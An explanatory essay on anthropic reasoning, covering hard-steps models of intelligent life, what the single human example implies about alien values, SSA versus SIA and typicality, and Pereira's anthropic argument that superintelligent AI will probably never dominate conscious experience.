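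So we can infer very little from the dates of hard steps about how hard they were, but we can infer something about how many there were. If intelligence needs *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t^n*. Among planets that complete them within a habitable lifetime *T*, the fraction that do so by time *t* is therefore (*t*/*T*)^*n*. With *t* = 4.5 billion years and *T* = 5.6 billion, seven hard steps give about 0.2, so a fifth of the successful planets would finish at least as early as Earth did. Fifty steps give less than one in 50,000, so a series that long is very implausible.

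On average, *n* hard steps divide the habitable lifetime into *n* + 1 equal parts, the last of which is the time left after the final step. Earth has about a fifth of its habitable lifetime left, which suggests around four steps. Carter first proposed one or two, because he thought Earth would stay habitable for much longer. A few steps spread over billions of years are unlikely to fall close together, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that probably at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

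Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) turned Carter's argument into a statistical calculation in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. Their fullest version has four transitions: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence. They started by assuming that the average time each transition takes could be anywhere from a few minutes to ten billion billion years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Then they took account of when the transitions happened on Earth, and corrected for the fact that only planets where all of them happened have observers.

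Before the dates were considered, there was an 18 percent probability that the rates would give an Earth-like planet more than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligence in time. With one plausible set of dates, that probability fell to 0.03 percent.

The estimate of how rare intelligence is depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The dates make very fast transitions improbable, but they fit slow transitions and absurdly slow ones equally well, so the upper limit of ten billion billion years strongly affects the result. In a version with three transitions, the team would have had to lower the limit to about 40 billion years to put even 10 percent of the probability on rates that give intelligence a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving. They consider a limit that low unreasonable, but a biologist who thought the transitions were well enough understood could reasonably disagree.

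A second independent origin of one of these transitions would be much more informative. In the mathematical version of the rule about side branches, the probability that a transition would happen twice on one planet falls towards zero as its assumed average time grows. A repeated transition therefore cannot be astronomically rare. Multicellular life, for example, has evolved more than 40 times. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that SIA would reverse their conclusion, but they object that it would equally undermine any other scientific result that implied fewer observers.

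### A planet that was not ready

Carter could think of no reason why intelligence should have been delayed on Earth, so he dismissed the idea that it usually evolves quickly. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that geologists can easily think of reasons. To survive for long, humans need a little over half of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of Earth's history. Open fires, and therefore industry, need about 88 percent of today's level. If we count from when the air became breathable, humans appeared fairly quickly, within hundreds of millions of years.

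The team applies this idea to five candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes, animals, and humans. This kind of photosynthesis may not have been possible until the oceans cooled. Eukaryotes and animals needed oxygen, though much less than humans do. In this model, each transition was likely once conditions allowed it, and we appeared late in Earth's history because the planet took so long to become suitable for us.

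Each of these transitions seems to have happened only once, which supporters of hard steps take as a sign of improbability. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. Some transitions may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting groups dying out and leaving no recognisable trace. They give the example of the amoeba *Paulinella*, which gained the ability to photosynthesize by taking in a bacterium, more than 900 million years after the ancestor of plants had done something similar. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out two billion years ago, biologists would probably believe that photosynthesis had been acquired in this way only once.

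In other cases, the first group to make a transition may have prevented others from making it, either by filling the available niche or by changing the planet. For example, early life needed an atmosphere without oxygen to get started, and its descendants filled the atmosphere with oxygen.

These explanations show that a unique event need not have been improbable, but not that any of the five was likely. Mills and colleagues say they have not refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the rise of oxygen to be fairly predictable. If most planets with photosynthesis never accumulate enough oxygen, there is still a hard step, but it is geological. They cite models in which oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had begun.

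Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a simple version of the oxygen objection. In their test, the second-to-last transition could not happen until there was enough oxygen, and the last could not happen until vertebrates lived on land. Fast rates then became much more probable, but over 60 percent of the probability remained on rates that give intelligence less than one chance in a trillion of evolving. They also argue that a rival theory has to explain why several transitions took so long, not just the last. Mills and colleagues try to do this, though their explanation for photosynthesis depends on how hot the early oceans were, which is disputed.

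Researchers have not settled the disagreement. In Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), the physicist Paul Davies calls the case "far from proven either way". *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers the genetic code and symbolic language as possible bottlenecks, close to the two hard steps that Carter first proposed. Andrew Watson of the University of Exeter, who has long worked on the model, accepts that environmental changes caused delays but thinks there were hard steps too. He expects telescopes to find planets with signs of simple life like that of the early Earth, and nothing more advanced. Mills and colleagues predict that oxygen-rich atmospheres will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson thinks astronomers should find out this century who is right.

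### What the guarantee covers

The selection effect guarantees only that observers will find that their species has the traits it needs to ask about its origins. A nervous system or an equivalent is presumably necessary, and echolocation is not. Whether concern for strangers is necessary depends on whether the solitary hunters in the invented galaxy could have built their telescopes without it. Developing science may require a species whose members trust strangers, or trade and the fear of punishment may be enough.

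## How much a single example can show

Suppose that a species can build telescopes whether or not it cares about strangers. Then the species asking this question could have been an uncaring one, so the fact that most humans do care is evidence about intelligent species in general. Premise 3 of the argument from the human case is that humans are a fair sample of those species. One fair example can show a good deal, so the common objection that a sample of one shows almost nothing is too strong. It is harder to say whether humans are a fair example.

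Unless a source is named, the figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose you think that either 90 percent or 10 percent of intelligent species care about strangers, and that both are equally likely. You meet one species at random, and it cares about strangers. This was nine times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so the odds in favor of the first rise from even to 9 to 1. The chance that the next species will also care is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, up from 50 percent. A second caring species would multiply the odds by nine again, so the first example is as strong a piece of evidence as any later one.

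If every frequency of a trait among intelligent species, from 0 to 100 percent, seems equally likely at the start, one example raises the chance that the next species has the trait from 1/2 to 2/3. This follows from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that after *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of another success is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) applies similar reasoning to Alice, a woman who has spent her life in a jail cell. She knows that she was born in Wales and has read that the USA exists, but she has no idea how many people live in either. If she starts by treating every division of people between the two countries as equally likely, her own birth raises the probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. She is wrong, and someone from Monaco who reasoned the same way would be even more wrong. Brewer and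 colleagues reply that any statistical method misleads people who get unusual data, and that very few people come from Monaco. In the invented galaxy where one intelligent species in a hundred cares about others, that species is like the person from Monaco, because its own case is unusual and would mislead it.

The result also depends on prior beliefs. *Beyond Mediocrity* (Balbi and Lingam, 2023), a study of how common life is, compares three starting assumptions about an unknown frequency. The optimistic one treats all frequencies as equally likely. The neutral one treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, down to one in 10^15. The pessimistic one puts nearly all the probability close to the bottom of that range. Given one fair example with the trait, the expected frequency would be 2/3 under the optimistic assumption, 1/2 under the neutral one and about 3 percent under the pessimistic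 one, up from about 3 in 100 trillion. So one fair example is very strong evidence that a trait is not astronomically rare. It is much weaker evidence about whether 30 percent of species have the trait or 90 percent, because such an example is only three times as likely if 90 percent have it.

The number of alternatives matters too. If there are ten possible sets of values, and every way of dividing species among them is equally likely, one example raises the expected share of our own set from 10 percent to 2/11, or about 18 percent. If there are a million, it rises from one in a million to about two in a million. Humanlike values in the narrow sense, meaning the detailed mix of concerns that humans have, are presumably one set among a great many. The human example could therefore make it quite probable that most intelligent species care about strangers, but leave it very improbable that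 most hold funerals and tell jokes.

### Choosing the trait after looking

People who argue from the human case already knew what humans were like, so they did not usually pick a trait first and then check whether humans had it.

Suppose there are 20 traits that someone might find striking in an intelligent species, such as kindness, curiosity, humour and a love of music, and that each occurs independently in only 10 percent of intelligent species. The chance that humans have at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. Someone looking for a human trait to attribute to intelligence will therefore usually find one, even if intelligence produces none of the 20. A real tendency could raise the chance of a match to 100 percent at most, so finding a match favours a real tendency by no more than 1/0.88, or about 1.1 to 1.

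Seeing which traits humans have helps less than one would expect. Suppose intelligence either has no effect on the 20 traits or makes exactly one of them 90 percent likely. You think these two possibilities are equally probable, and you have no idea which trait it would be. Humans have two of the 20, as you would expect by chance, and kindness is one of them. The probability that intelligence makes any of the traits more likely stays at exactly one half. The probability that it makes kindness more likely rises ninefold, but only from 2.5 percent to 22.5 percent, because kindness began as one candidate among 20. If the traits tend to occur together, there are in effect fewer candidates, so the evidence is weakened less.

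The cosmologist Fergus Simpson calls this mistake the posterior selection fallacy and illustrates it with a geographical example in *Apocalypse Now?*. He imagines knowing how many people were born south of his birthplace, at 56 degrees north, but nothing about the north. The number born further south is a reasonable first estimate of the number born further north. But if he started counting at the Mediterranean because it happened to be nearby, he would find few people between it and himself, and he should not conclude that there are few people to the north. Starting with a trait because humans have it is like starting at the Mediterranean because it is nearby.

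Kindness is arguably a natural trait to ask about, because even a species without any would want to know whether its neighbours were kind, since it would prefer not to be harmed. That reason doesn't apply to humour. But a species will tend to think its own habits are the important ones, and intelligent spiders that ate their mates might well begin by asking whether aliens did so too.

### Traits that affect who is looking

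Even a trait chosen in advance can mislead if it affects how many observers there are. Balbi and Lingam imagine an urn containing many red and white balls in unknown proportions. If you draw a ball at random and it is white, you can reasonably infer that white balls are common. Now suppose you are asleep while somebody else draws the balls and wakes you only when a white one appears. You would see a white ball whether there were a million of them or just one, so seeing one is "essentially useless" as a guide to the proportion.

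Balbi and Lingam compare the sleeper to humans considering how often life begins. On their neutral assumption, if the galaxy has ten million habitable planets, life on Earth lets them conclude with 95 percent confidence only that life begins on more than about one such planet in ten million. If no species could ask the question without concern for strangers, and only then, that concern would be like the white ball that wakes the sleeper. In intermediate cases, a ball of either colour can wake the sleeper, but a white one is more likely to.

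Cooperation may be one of these. Garriga and Vilenkin (2007) point out in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* that modern astronomy and particle physics are collective enterprises that need the resources of a whole civilisation. If science requires large-scale cooperation, every species with scientists will find that it cooperates, and it can't infer from this how common cooperation is. However, such cooperation need not involve kindness.

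Cooperation could also lead to larger populations, and most individuals belong to large groups. Simpson (2015) notes in *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets* that more than 98 percent of people live in a country larger than the median country. The same would be true of planets if their populations varied as much, so any trait that goes with a large population will be more common among observers than among species.

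Suppose that 10 percent of intelligent species cooperate on a large scale and have populations 100 times as large as those of other species. Among ten species, the cooperative one then has 100 observers for every nine in the rest combined, so about 92 percent of observers belong to a cooperative species. If 90 percent of species cooperated, the figure would be 99.9 percent. Finding yourself in a cooperative species therefore favours the 90 percent hypothesis over the 10 percent one by only about 1.1 to 1.

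More generally, if each cooperative species contributes *k* times as many observers as each of the others, the ratio is 9(*k* + 9)/(9*k* + 1). The table gives the results for several values of *k*, assuming even prior odds.

| Observers per cooperative species, compared with other species | Ratio favouring "90 percent cooperate" over "10 percent cooperate" | Chance that the next species cooperates |
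|---|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 43 to 1 | 88% |
| The same number | 9 to 1 | 82% |
| 10 times as many | 1.9 to 1 | 62% |
| 100 times as many | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |

Several effects can multiply to make *k* large. *Bayesian evidence for the prevalence of waterworlds* (2016) describes a similar case with land area. A planet with more habitable land is more likely to produce an intelligent species and can also support more of its members, so the expected number of observers rises with the square of the area. Likewise, if cooperation made a species ten times as likely to develop science and ten times as populous, *k* would be 100.

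But *k* could also be less than one, as in the first row of the table, which would make the human example stronger evidence than it first appeared. Simpson's formula for the total number of individuals a civilisation produces divides by average lifespan, because a population of a given size needs fewer births if its members live longer. A species that cares for its sick might therefore produce fewer individuals than one that does not. Nobody knows the value of *k* for cooperation, let alone for concern for strangers.

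### How narrow the reference class can be

These calculations use the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all intelligent observers as the reference class. If the class contained only observers whose species cooperate, they would all find that their species cooperates under either hypothesis, so the ratio would be exactly 1. Restricting the class this way looks like an easy way to dismiss the human example.

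Brewer and colleagues think such a narrow class is a mistake, because the reference class must be at least as wide as the group the question is about. If Alice wants to know what share of British people are Welsh, she has to count herself among British people, since counting herself only among the Welsh would mean that her birth in Wales gave her no evidence about that share. Widening the class beyond Britain does no harm, because the share of all people who are Welsh equals the share who are British multiplied by the share of British people who are Welsh, and her birth in Wales is evidence that both factors are large.

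We should not compare ourselves only with observers who are currently asking the question. The physicist Ken Olum explains why in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, written before physicists discovered the Higgs particle in 2012. He considers the hypothesis that the particle is fairly light. Experiments had not found a light one, which was good evidence against the hypothesis, because most civilisations that ran such experiments would have found a light particle if it existed. But civilisations that have found the particle no longer wonder about its mass. If we compare ourselves only with those still wondering, none of them has found it, whether or not the particle is light, so our own failure to find it is no longer evidence. We can therefore leave out species that could never have produced observers, but not species that have settled the question or lost interest in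 it.

Followers of the self-indication assumption (SIA) avoid this difficulty by counting the observers in our position, all of whom belong to cooperative species. If the two hypotheses agree about how many intelligent species there are, the first implies nine times as many such observers as the second, however large their populations are. The ratio is therefore 9 to 1 for any value of *k*. The drawback is that SIA strongly favors crowded universes, as the previous section described.

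Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, tries to remove the selection effect in another way. Whitmire argues that because we already know life began on Earth, we should ask how probable it was before it began. That probability was close to 1 if life begins easily and less than 1/10 if it does not. If we start with even odds, the probability that life begins easily is then above 91 percent. To apply the same method to cooperation, we would ask how likely it was, before humans evolved, that they would cooperate, and the ratio would be 9 to 1 again.

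Whitmire's main analogy concerns your own conception. Suppose couples who use contraception have a 1 percent chance of conceiving in a year, other couples have an 85 percent chance, and you think it equally likely that your parents did or did not use it. Your existence makes it about 99 percent likely that they did not. This inference is correct because both kinds of couple exist and most children come from the couples who conceive easily. But the question about life is whether it begins easily on Earth-like planets in general. If conception were difficult for every couple, a world with enough couples would still contain people, and all of them would find that their parents had succeeded. Imagining the situation in advance does not help either, because the sleeper in Balbi and Lingam's example can be certain, before anyone draws a ball, that any ball she sees will be white.

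### The dispute over typicality

Typicality is the assumption that humans are ordinary members of some class of observers. Physicists have argued about it at length, mostly because some theories predict a multiverse, a vast collection of regions with different physical properties. To test such a theory, physicists need some idea of what an observer should expect to see.

*Are We Typical?* (Hartle and Srednicki 2007) argues that we should not assume that we are typical without evidence. Hartle and Srednicki imagine a theory on which intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans. If we assumed that humans were typical of the solar system's intelligent inhabitants, we could reject this theory without looking at Jupiter, which they find absurd. They call it the selection fallacy to calculate as though we had been picked at random from among humans and Jovians when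 no such selection took place.

In their view, our evidence is only that beings with our data exist somewhere. They illustrate this with a universe that goes through cycles, each either red or blue. Observers who see red learn that at least one red cycle contains observers, and the number of observers who see blue is irrelevant.

Hartle and Srednicki say that our data should include all the information we have. In a universe of modest size, an exact copy of human history is very unlikely to occur anywhere, but it is about nine times as likely if nine times as many species are like us in the relevant respect, so the ratio is 9 to 1. If the universe is so vast that every possible history occurs somewhere, our data will exist on either hypothesis and the ratio is 1. Oddly, on this view, the value of the human example would depend on how much space there is beyond the part we can see.

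The mathematician Martin Barlow thinks Hartle and Srednicki's rule contains a simple error. In *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024), he considers 1,000 cycles that almost certainly all contain observers. In one theory every cycle is red, and in the other one cycle is red and the rest are blue. Under the rule, observers who see red should still think the two theories about equally likely, even though seeing red would be a remarkable coincidence if the second were true. Barlow says Hartle and Srednicki have confused "we exist and observe red" with "someone exists and observes red". Under the second theory, it is nearly certain that someone sees red and nearly certain that someone sees blue. Those cannot both be the probabilities of what we see, because they add up to almost 2.

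Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, also objects that the probabilities of all possible observations should add up to 1, and argues that the assumption that we are typical does better once they do. Page agrees with Hartle and Srednicki that a theory is not wrong merely because it makes us atypical. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) raises the more practical objection that Hartle and Srednicki's rule would put an end to experimental science. In a large enough universe, every possible result of an experiment turns up in some laboratory, so no result could count against any theory.

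These objections show that we need some way of weighting observers, and Brewer and colleagues explain why the weighting does not require a literal lottery. In the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a game show, a contestant can give each of three doors a one-in-three chance of hiding the prize because she does not know where it is, without believing that anyone placed it at random. Similarly, someone who wrote a program to analyse its user's memories would not know which observer the user would be.

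### Hats and tables

Garriga and Vilenkin defend the opposite rule, that we should assume we are typical of any class we belong to unless we have evidence to the contrary. They call this the principle of mediocrity and deny that it rules out Jovians. If one accepts SIA, the greater number of observers makes the Jovian theory more probable, and finding oneself to be human then makes it less probable by exactly the same factor.

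Vilenkin (2011), in *The Principle of Mediocrity*, defends the rule that you should assume you are typical as a betting strategy. In his example, everyone at a meeting wears a hat they cannot see and must bet on its colour. They can see that 80 percent of the people around them have white hats and 20 percent have black ones. If everyone bets on white, 80 percent of them win, whereas if everyone tosses a coin, only half do. Someone with more information can do better. A woman who notices that most of the women have black hats should bet on black.

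In the human case, we can see only our own hat. The strategy still works if the bet is about individuals, because when everyone bets that most hats are the same colour as their own, 80 percent of them win. But premise 3 is about species. Suppose the guests sit at tables, everyone at a table wears the same colour, and they have to bet on the colour at most of the tables. If one table in ten is white and the white tables seat 100 times as many people, about 92 percent of the guests will bet on white and lose. So typical observers can belong to a very untypical species, and showing that we are typical observers does not by itself establish premise 3.

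The physicist Lee Smolin makes a more basic complaint in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*. He calls the principle of mediocrity "too ambiguous to be useful", because everyone is typical in some classes and atypical in others. Smolin, for example, does not live in the most populous city or country, belong to the largest ethnic group or have a typical income. Humans could likewise be ordinary in their intelligence but very unusual in their kindness. Müller, in *The Anthropic Principle Revisited*, adds that we have no reason to think Earth resembles the average planet with intelligent life. People gave up the idea that Earth is the centre of the universe because of observations, and we have none of other inhabited planets.

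Smolin's main example is the doomsday argument, which assumes that we are typical humans and infers that roughly as many people will live after us as before us. Anyone in the past ten thousand years could have used this argument, and a person who used it ten thousand years ago would have been wrong, because far more people have lived since then than before. Smolin says the conclusion has been false in every case that anyone can check. But we can check it only for people who turned out to live early. No one can confirm the cases where it is true until the human race is over, so the cases we can check are a biased sample.

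Simpson argues that having many reference classes does no harm. A man born in Scotland can estimate how many Scots, Britons or Europeans were born to the north of him, and he will get a different but reasonable answer for each. Simpson also thinks we can establish typicality with evidence. Most people who list their blood type, hair colour and country of birth will find that they mostly belong to large categories. Someone with amnesia guessing their nationality should therefore give more weight to populous countries. If humans had colonised other planets, the same person should give more weight to populous planets, and Simpson sees no reason for this to change if the inhabitants had evolved there independently.

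The last step is the weakest. The list shows that a person is an ordinary human, which is not evidence that humans are an ordinary kind of observer. Even if the step succeeds, it counts against premise 3, because Simpson concludes that "typical beings do not live within typical populations". He infers from the fall in population density as body size rises that members of most intelligent species probably weigh more than 300 kilograms, about the weight of a polar bear. If we should expect to be unusually small because small animals are numerous, we should also expect to have any values that make a species numerous, even if few species have them.

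*Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) argues that we know too little to assume we are typical, but cannot ignore the question because it affects what theories predict. It also argues that assuming typicality does not always make our observations most probable. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) proposes testing the assumption quantitatively. One way to do this for humans is to treat *k* as unknown. Someone who thinks cooperative species are equally likely to have the same number of observers as others or 100 times as many gets a ratio of about 1.9 to 1, down from 9 to 1. Even a moderate suspicion that the sample is biased therefore makes the evidence much weaker.

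### Individuals or civilisations

Counting each civilisation once, however many members it has, would avoid the effect of population. *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology* does this in its version of the principle of mediocrity, which treats our civilisation as typical.

Garriga and Vilenkin show that both methods can be right, for different people. Suppose there are equal numbers of large and small civilisations, whose members do not know the size of their own. Each civilisation has one astronomer, who is about to make a measurement that will reveal its size. The astronomer should give each result a probability of one half, since half of all astronomers live in large civilisations. An ordinary citizen should expect to live in a large civilisation, because most citizens do. If large civilisations have 100 times as many members as small ones, the citizen's probability is 99 percent. The astronomer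 and the citizen assign different probabilities because they know different things about who they are.

It is not obvious which of them we resemble when we wonder what other species value. Olum gives a reason to worry about counting individuals. Some civilisations could have colonised a billion planets in their galaxy, with ten billion individuals on each. Even if only a tenth of existing civilisations were this large, all but about one individual in a hundred million would belong to one of them. We do not. Either almost no civilisation grows so large, or something is wrong with the reasoning. If we count civilisations instead, the difficulty disappears, because on Olum's assumptions nine civilisations in ten are small. (A later section considers a similar argument about why we are not far more intelligent than we are.)

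Olum is still reluctant to count civilisations. Suppose a letter invites you to join an experiment with equal numbers of groups of 10 and groups of 1,000. You should expect to be in a large group, and talking with the other members once the experiment begins should not change how surprising a small group would be. Scientists likewise work together as a civilisation, but this does not obviously make the civilisation the right thing to count.

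For premise 3, it matters a lot whether we count individuals or civilisations. If cooperative species have 100 times as many members as other species but are otherwise alike, counting individuals gives a ratio of 1.1 to 1, while counting civilisations restores it to 9 to 1. But counting civilisations corrects only for differences in population. If cooperation also made a species ten times as likely to become a civilisation, the ratio would fall to 1.9 to 1 even with each civilisation counted once.

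## Why we are human and not far more intelligent

*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that if civilisations often build thinking machines that outlast them, a randomly chosen observer in a large universe might be more likely to be artificial than biological. In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Pereira (2017) treats the fact that we are human as evidence that minds far more intelligent than ours will never account for most conscious experience, and infers that people will probably not create any.

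The argument starts from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), and Pereira takes the reference class to be all conscious observers, at every place and time. But humans are not typical conscious observers even on Earth. If mice and herring are conscious, a conscious being picked at random would almost certainly not be human.

Bostrom had already made one helpful change to the rule. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he samples observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's life, so that a mind lasting eighty years counts for more than one lasting a second. He adds that a mind on a faster computer might have more of these moments per second, and wonders in a footnote whether clearer or more intense moments should count for more.

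Pereira turns that footnote into a rule, the Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption. Under this rule, you reason as if your present moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, each weighted by how much conscious experience it contains. He compares this to the Earth's surface, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans. Weighting also avoids an abrupt jump, in which a barely conscious creature counts as much as a person while a creature just short of consciousness counts for nothing.

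### From 90 percent to 1 percent

By superintelligent AI, Pereira means an AI that surpasses the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. If people create one such AI, then they or the AI will create many.
2. If there are many, they will have most of the conscious experience there ever is.
3. By weighted sampling, they probably do not have most of it, since we would then be very untypical.

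He concludes that people will probably not create superintelligent AI.

Suppose you are 90 percent confident that superintelligent minds will arrive, and you think that if they do, they will have 99.9 percent of all conscious experience. A random piece of experience is 1,000 times less likely to be human if they arrive than if they do not. Finding yourself human therefore lowers the odds of their arrival from 9:1 to 9:1,000, a probability of about 1 percent.

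Ordinary evidence can sometimes outweigh this. Someone who was 99.99 percent sure beforehand, perhaps because AI has advanced so quickly since 2017, would still be 91 percent sure afterwards. But the factor grows with the number of future conscious beings. A comment on the forum post *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* gives the example of 10^11 humans followed by 10^50 conscious machines, which produces a factor of 10^39, too large for any realistic evidence to outweigh.

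Pereira thinks the argument also makes human-level AI somewhat less likely, just as learning that a road is less than 100 miles long should make you less confident that it is at least 10 miles long. He does not say what would prevent superintelligence. We might destroy ourselves first, or it might be much harder to build than people imagine.

Pereira defends comparing ourselves with minds that do not exist yet by using an example from the philosopher John Leslie, in which experimenters give emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people several centuries later. If you receive an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later century, because almost everyone who bets that way will win. The example shows that people at different times can belong to one reference class. But both groups in it are certain to exist, whereas Pereira's argument is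 about whether the larger group will exist.

### How SIA restores the 90 percent

That difference matters to anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA), which Pereira does not discuss. A future with superintelligent minds contains 1,000 times as much conscious experience as a future without them. SIA therefore multiplies the odds of the superintelligent future by 1,000, from 9 to 1 to 9,000 to 1. Finding that you are human then divides the odds by 1,000, which brings them back to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. The two adjustments cancel because both futures contain the same number of people in your position.

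Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, shows that SIA cancels the doomsday argument in the same way, and defends SIA with a thought experiment. An experimenter tosses a coin and puts one person in each of ten numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You are in one of the first ten. If she picked her subjects at random from a large pool, tails made you 100 times as likely to be picked but, once picked, only a hundredth as likely to be in the first ten rooms, so heads and tails are equally likely. If she was bound to include you either way, heads is 99 percent likely. Olum thinks our own existence is like the first case. Everyone in the rooms could assume they were bound to be included, but the experimenter cannot have guaranteed a place to all thousand people if heads would have left her with only ten.

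Bostrom agrees that the two effects cancel exactly, but he rejects SIA because it favours crowded universes so strongly. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, also in his book, he imagines a philosopher who tells physicists not to bother testing two theories, because the one that implies a trillion times as many observers is almost certainly true. Olum replies that SSA leads to presumptuous predictions too. A gambler who plans to spend her winnings on space colonies would have to expect fair dice to go against her, since winning would make her one of the very earliest humans. Similarly, under Pereira's rule, a laboratory that resolved to create a trillion conscious machines if a coin landed heads would have reason to expect tails.

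So the argument works only for people who accept SSA and reject SIA, and even they have to accept its other premises.

### If the machines might not be conscious

Unconscious machines have no experience to sample, however intelligent they are. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. Searle concludes that a computer, which also only follows rules, understands nothing. Pereira replies that single neurons understand nothing either, yet brains are conscious, so the whole system could understand Chinese even if the man does not. He adds that Searle accepts the brain is a kind of machine, so people might build a conscious superintelligence by copying biology.

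These replies show that such minds could be conscious, but premise 2 requires that they would be. The evidence on that is poor. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports McClelland's observation that almost all we understand about consciousness comes from living organisms, and that advocates and sceptics of AI consciousness both tend to overstate what this shows. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth warns against linking consciousness to intelligence merely because the two go together in humans. The argument from the human case makes a similar leap from intelligence to values.

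Even a small doubt that superintelligence would be conscious changes the result a great deal. If you still give superintelligence a 90 percent chance of arriving, but think there is a one in ten chance that it would be unconscious, you start with three possibilities: conscious superintelligence at 81 percent, unconscious superintelligence at 9 percent and none at 10 percent. Finding yourself human divides the first by 1,000 and leaves the other two unchanged. The probability that superintelligence arrives then falls to 48 percent instead of 1 percent. If the chance that it would be unconscious is one in two, the probability falls only to 82 percent.

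In both cases, the probability that superintelligence both arrives and is conscious falls sharply. *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* draws roughly this conclusion, though its author calls the post a musing and is more inclined to think that anthropic reasoning is a bad way to predict a civilisation's future.

Pereira also considers whether future computers might mostly run simulations full of humanlike minds, which would keep human experience common. He replies that no computer can simulate, in real time, a universe as complex as its own, so simulations within simulations would hold fewer and fewer minds. A designer could save computing power by leaving out most of the surroundings, but Pereira thinks the inhabitants would then probably lead impoverished lives unlike ours. Even if a simulation can contain only so much, a superintelligence could still devote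 a large share of its computers to humanlike minds.

### Neurons

Pereira admits that weighting may not make humans typical. He suggests testing whether it does with something like Φ, the measure of consciousness used in integrated information theory. A cruder measure is the number of neurons, which What We Owe the Future's *Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023) describes as the best available proxy for intelligence.

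By this measure, humans are still far from typical. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* estimates that Earth has between 10^23 and 10^24 neurons, most of them in nematode worms, fish, and small land arthropods such as springtails. The 7.3 billion people alive in 2015 had about 6.3 × 10^20, or less than 1 percent. That is more than all wild mammals and birds had combined, so humans would be fairly typical if only mammals and birds were conscious.

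Consciousness might also grow faster than the number of neurons. If it grew with the square of that number, then by the blog's figures, humans would have nearly all the experience on Earth today. But a single mind with as many neurons as all 7.3 billion people would have 7.3 billion times as much experience as all of them combined. This supports Pereira's reply to another objection, that people might create only one superintelligence. He argues that one enormous mind could dominate as easily as many smaller ones.

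Past animals are harder to account for. The blog estimates that animals have lived through at least 10^32 neuron-years (one neuron living for one year). If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years, the human share is about four parts in a billion. Pereira's calculation still holds, because if superintelligent minds had 99.9 percent of all experience, a random piece of it would still be 1,000 times less likely to be human than without them. But if being human was already so improbable, it is hard to trust the same method's conclusion that we are probably typical.

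Standish (2008), in *Ants are not Conscious*, solves the animals problem by concluding that most animals are not conscious. Small animals greatly outnumber large ones. Standish calculates that if every animal down to the size of a tiny worm were conscious, only about one conscious animal in 100,000 would weigh more than ten kilograms. Since we weigh more than that, he is 99.7 percent confident that they are not all conscious. He is only about 90 percent confident that not all mammals are conscious, which he treats as inconclusive. If most animals are not conscious, weighting would be unnecessary, but it is strange to infer that ants are not conscious from our own body weight. SIA cancels this inference too, because the number of humans is the same whether or not ants are conscious.

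### Minds we could have been

A reference class that contained humans but no superintelligent minds would also defeat the argument. Olum shows how much this choice matters with a version of his experiment in which chimpanzees fill the other 990 rooms if the coin lands tails. Under SSA, a human in one of the first ten rooms should be nearly certain of heads if chimpanzees belong to the reference class, and undecided if they do not. Olum finds it absurd that she should need to know how clever chimpanzees are when she already knows that she isn't one.

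In his *FAQ* on the doomsday argument, Bostrom says that how wide the reference class should be is an unsolved problem. If the class excludes more advanced beings, the argument may mean only that humans will soon evolve into something else. If it includes them, the argument implies that there will probably never be many of them. He suspects that the choice will always be partly subjective, but he rules out a class containing only observers whose experience is indistinguishable from one's own, because it would prevent cosmologists from testing theories about very large universes.

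Someone who gave equal weight to a class with superintelligent minds and a class without them could average the two answers, 1 percent and 90 percent, and get about 45 percent. But it is hard to find a principled boundary for which minds to include. A commenter on the forum post *an antropic argument for post singularity antinatalism* asks whether we should also be confident that no AI will fill the universe with slime mould, dolphins or Neanderthals. The commenter adds that if an AI were going to fill the universe with simulated people who believed they were about to finish building an AI, being an AI researcher would be strong evidence that it had succeeded.

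The argument also depends on other civilisations. Bostrom points out that if we knew what proportion of civilisations grew very large, SSA would not make ours less likely to do so than ordinary evidence suggests. The higher prior probability of being in a large civilisation would cancel the lower probability of being early in it. The same holds for civilisations that produce superintelligence. Since we do not know the proportion, the argument instead gives us reason to lower our estimate of it. Pereira accepts this and says his conclusion applies to the whole universe, not just Earth.

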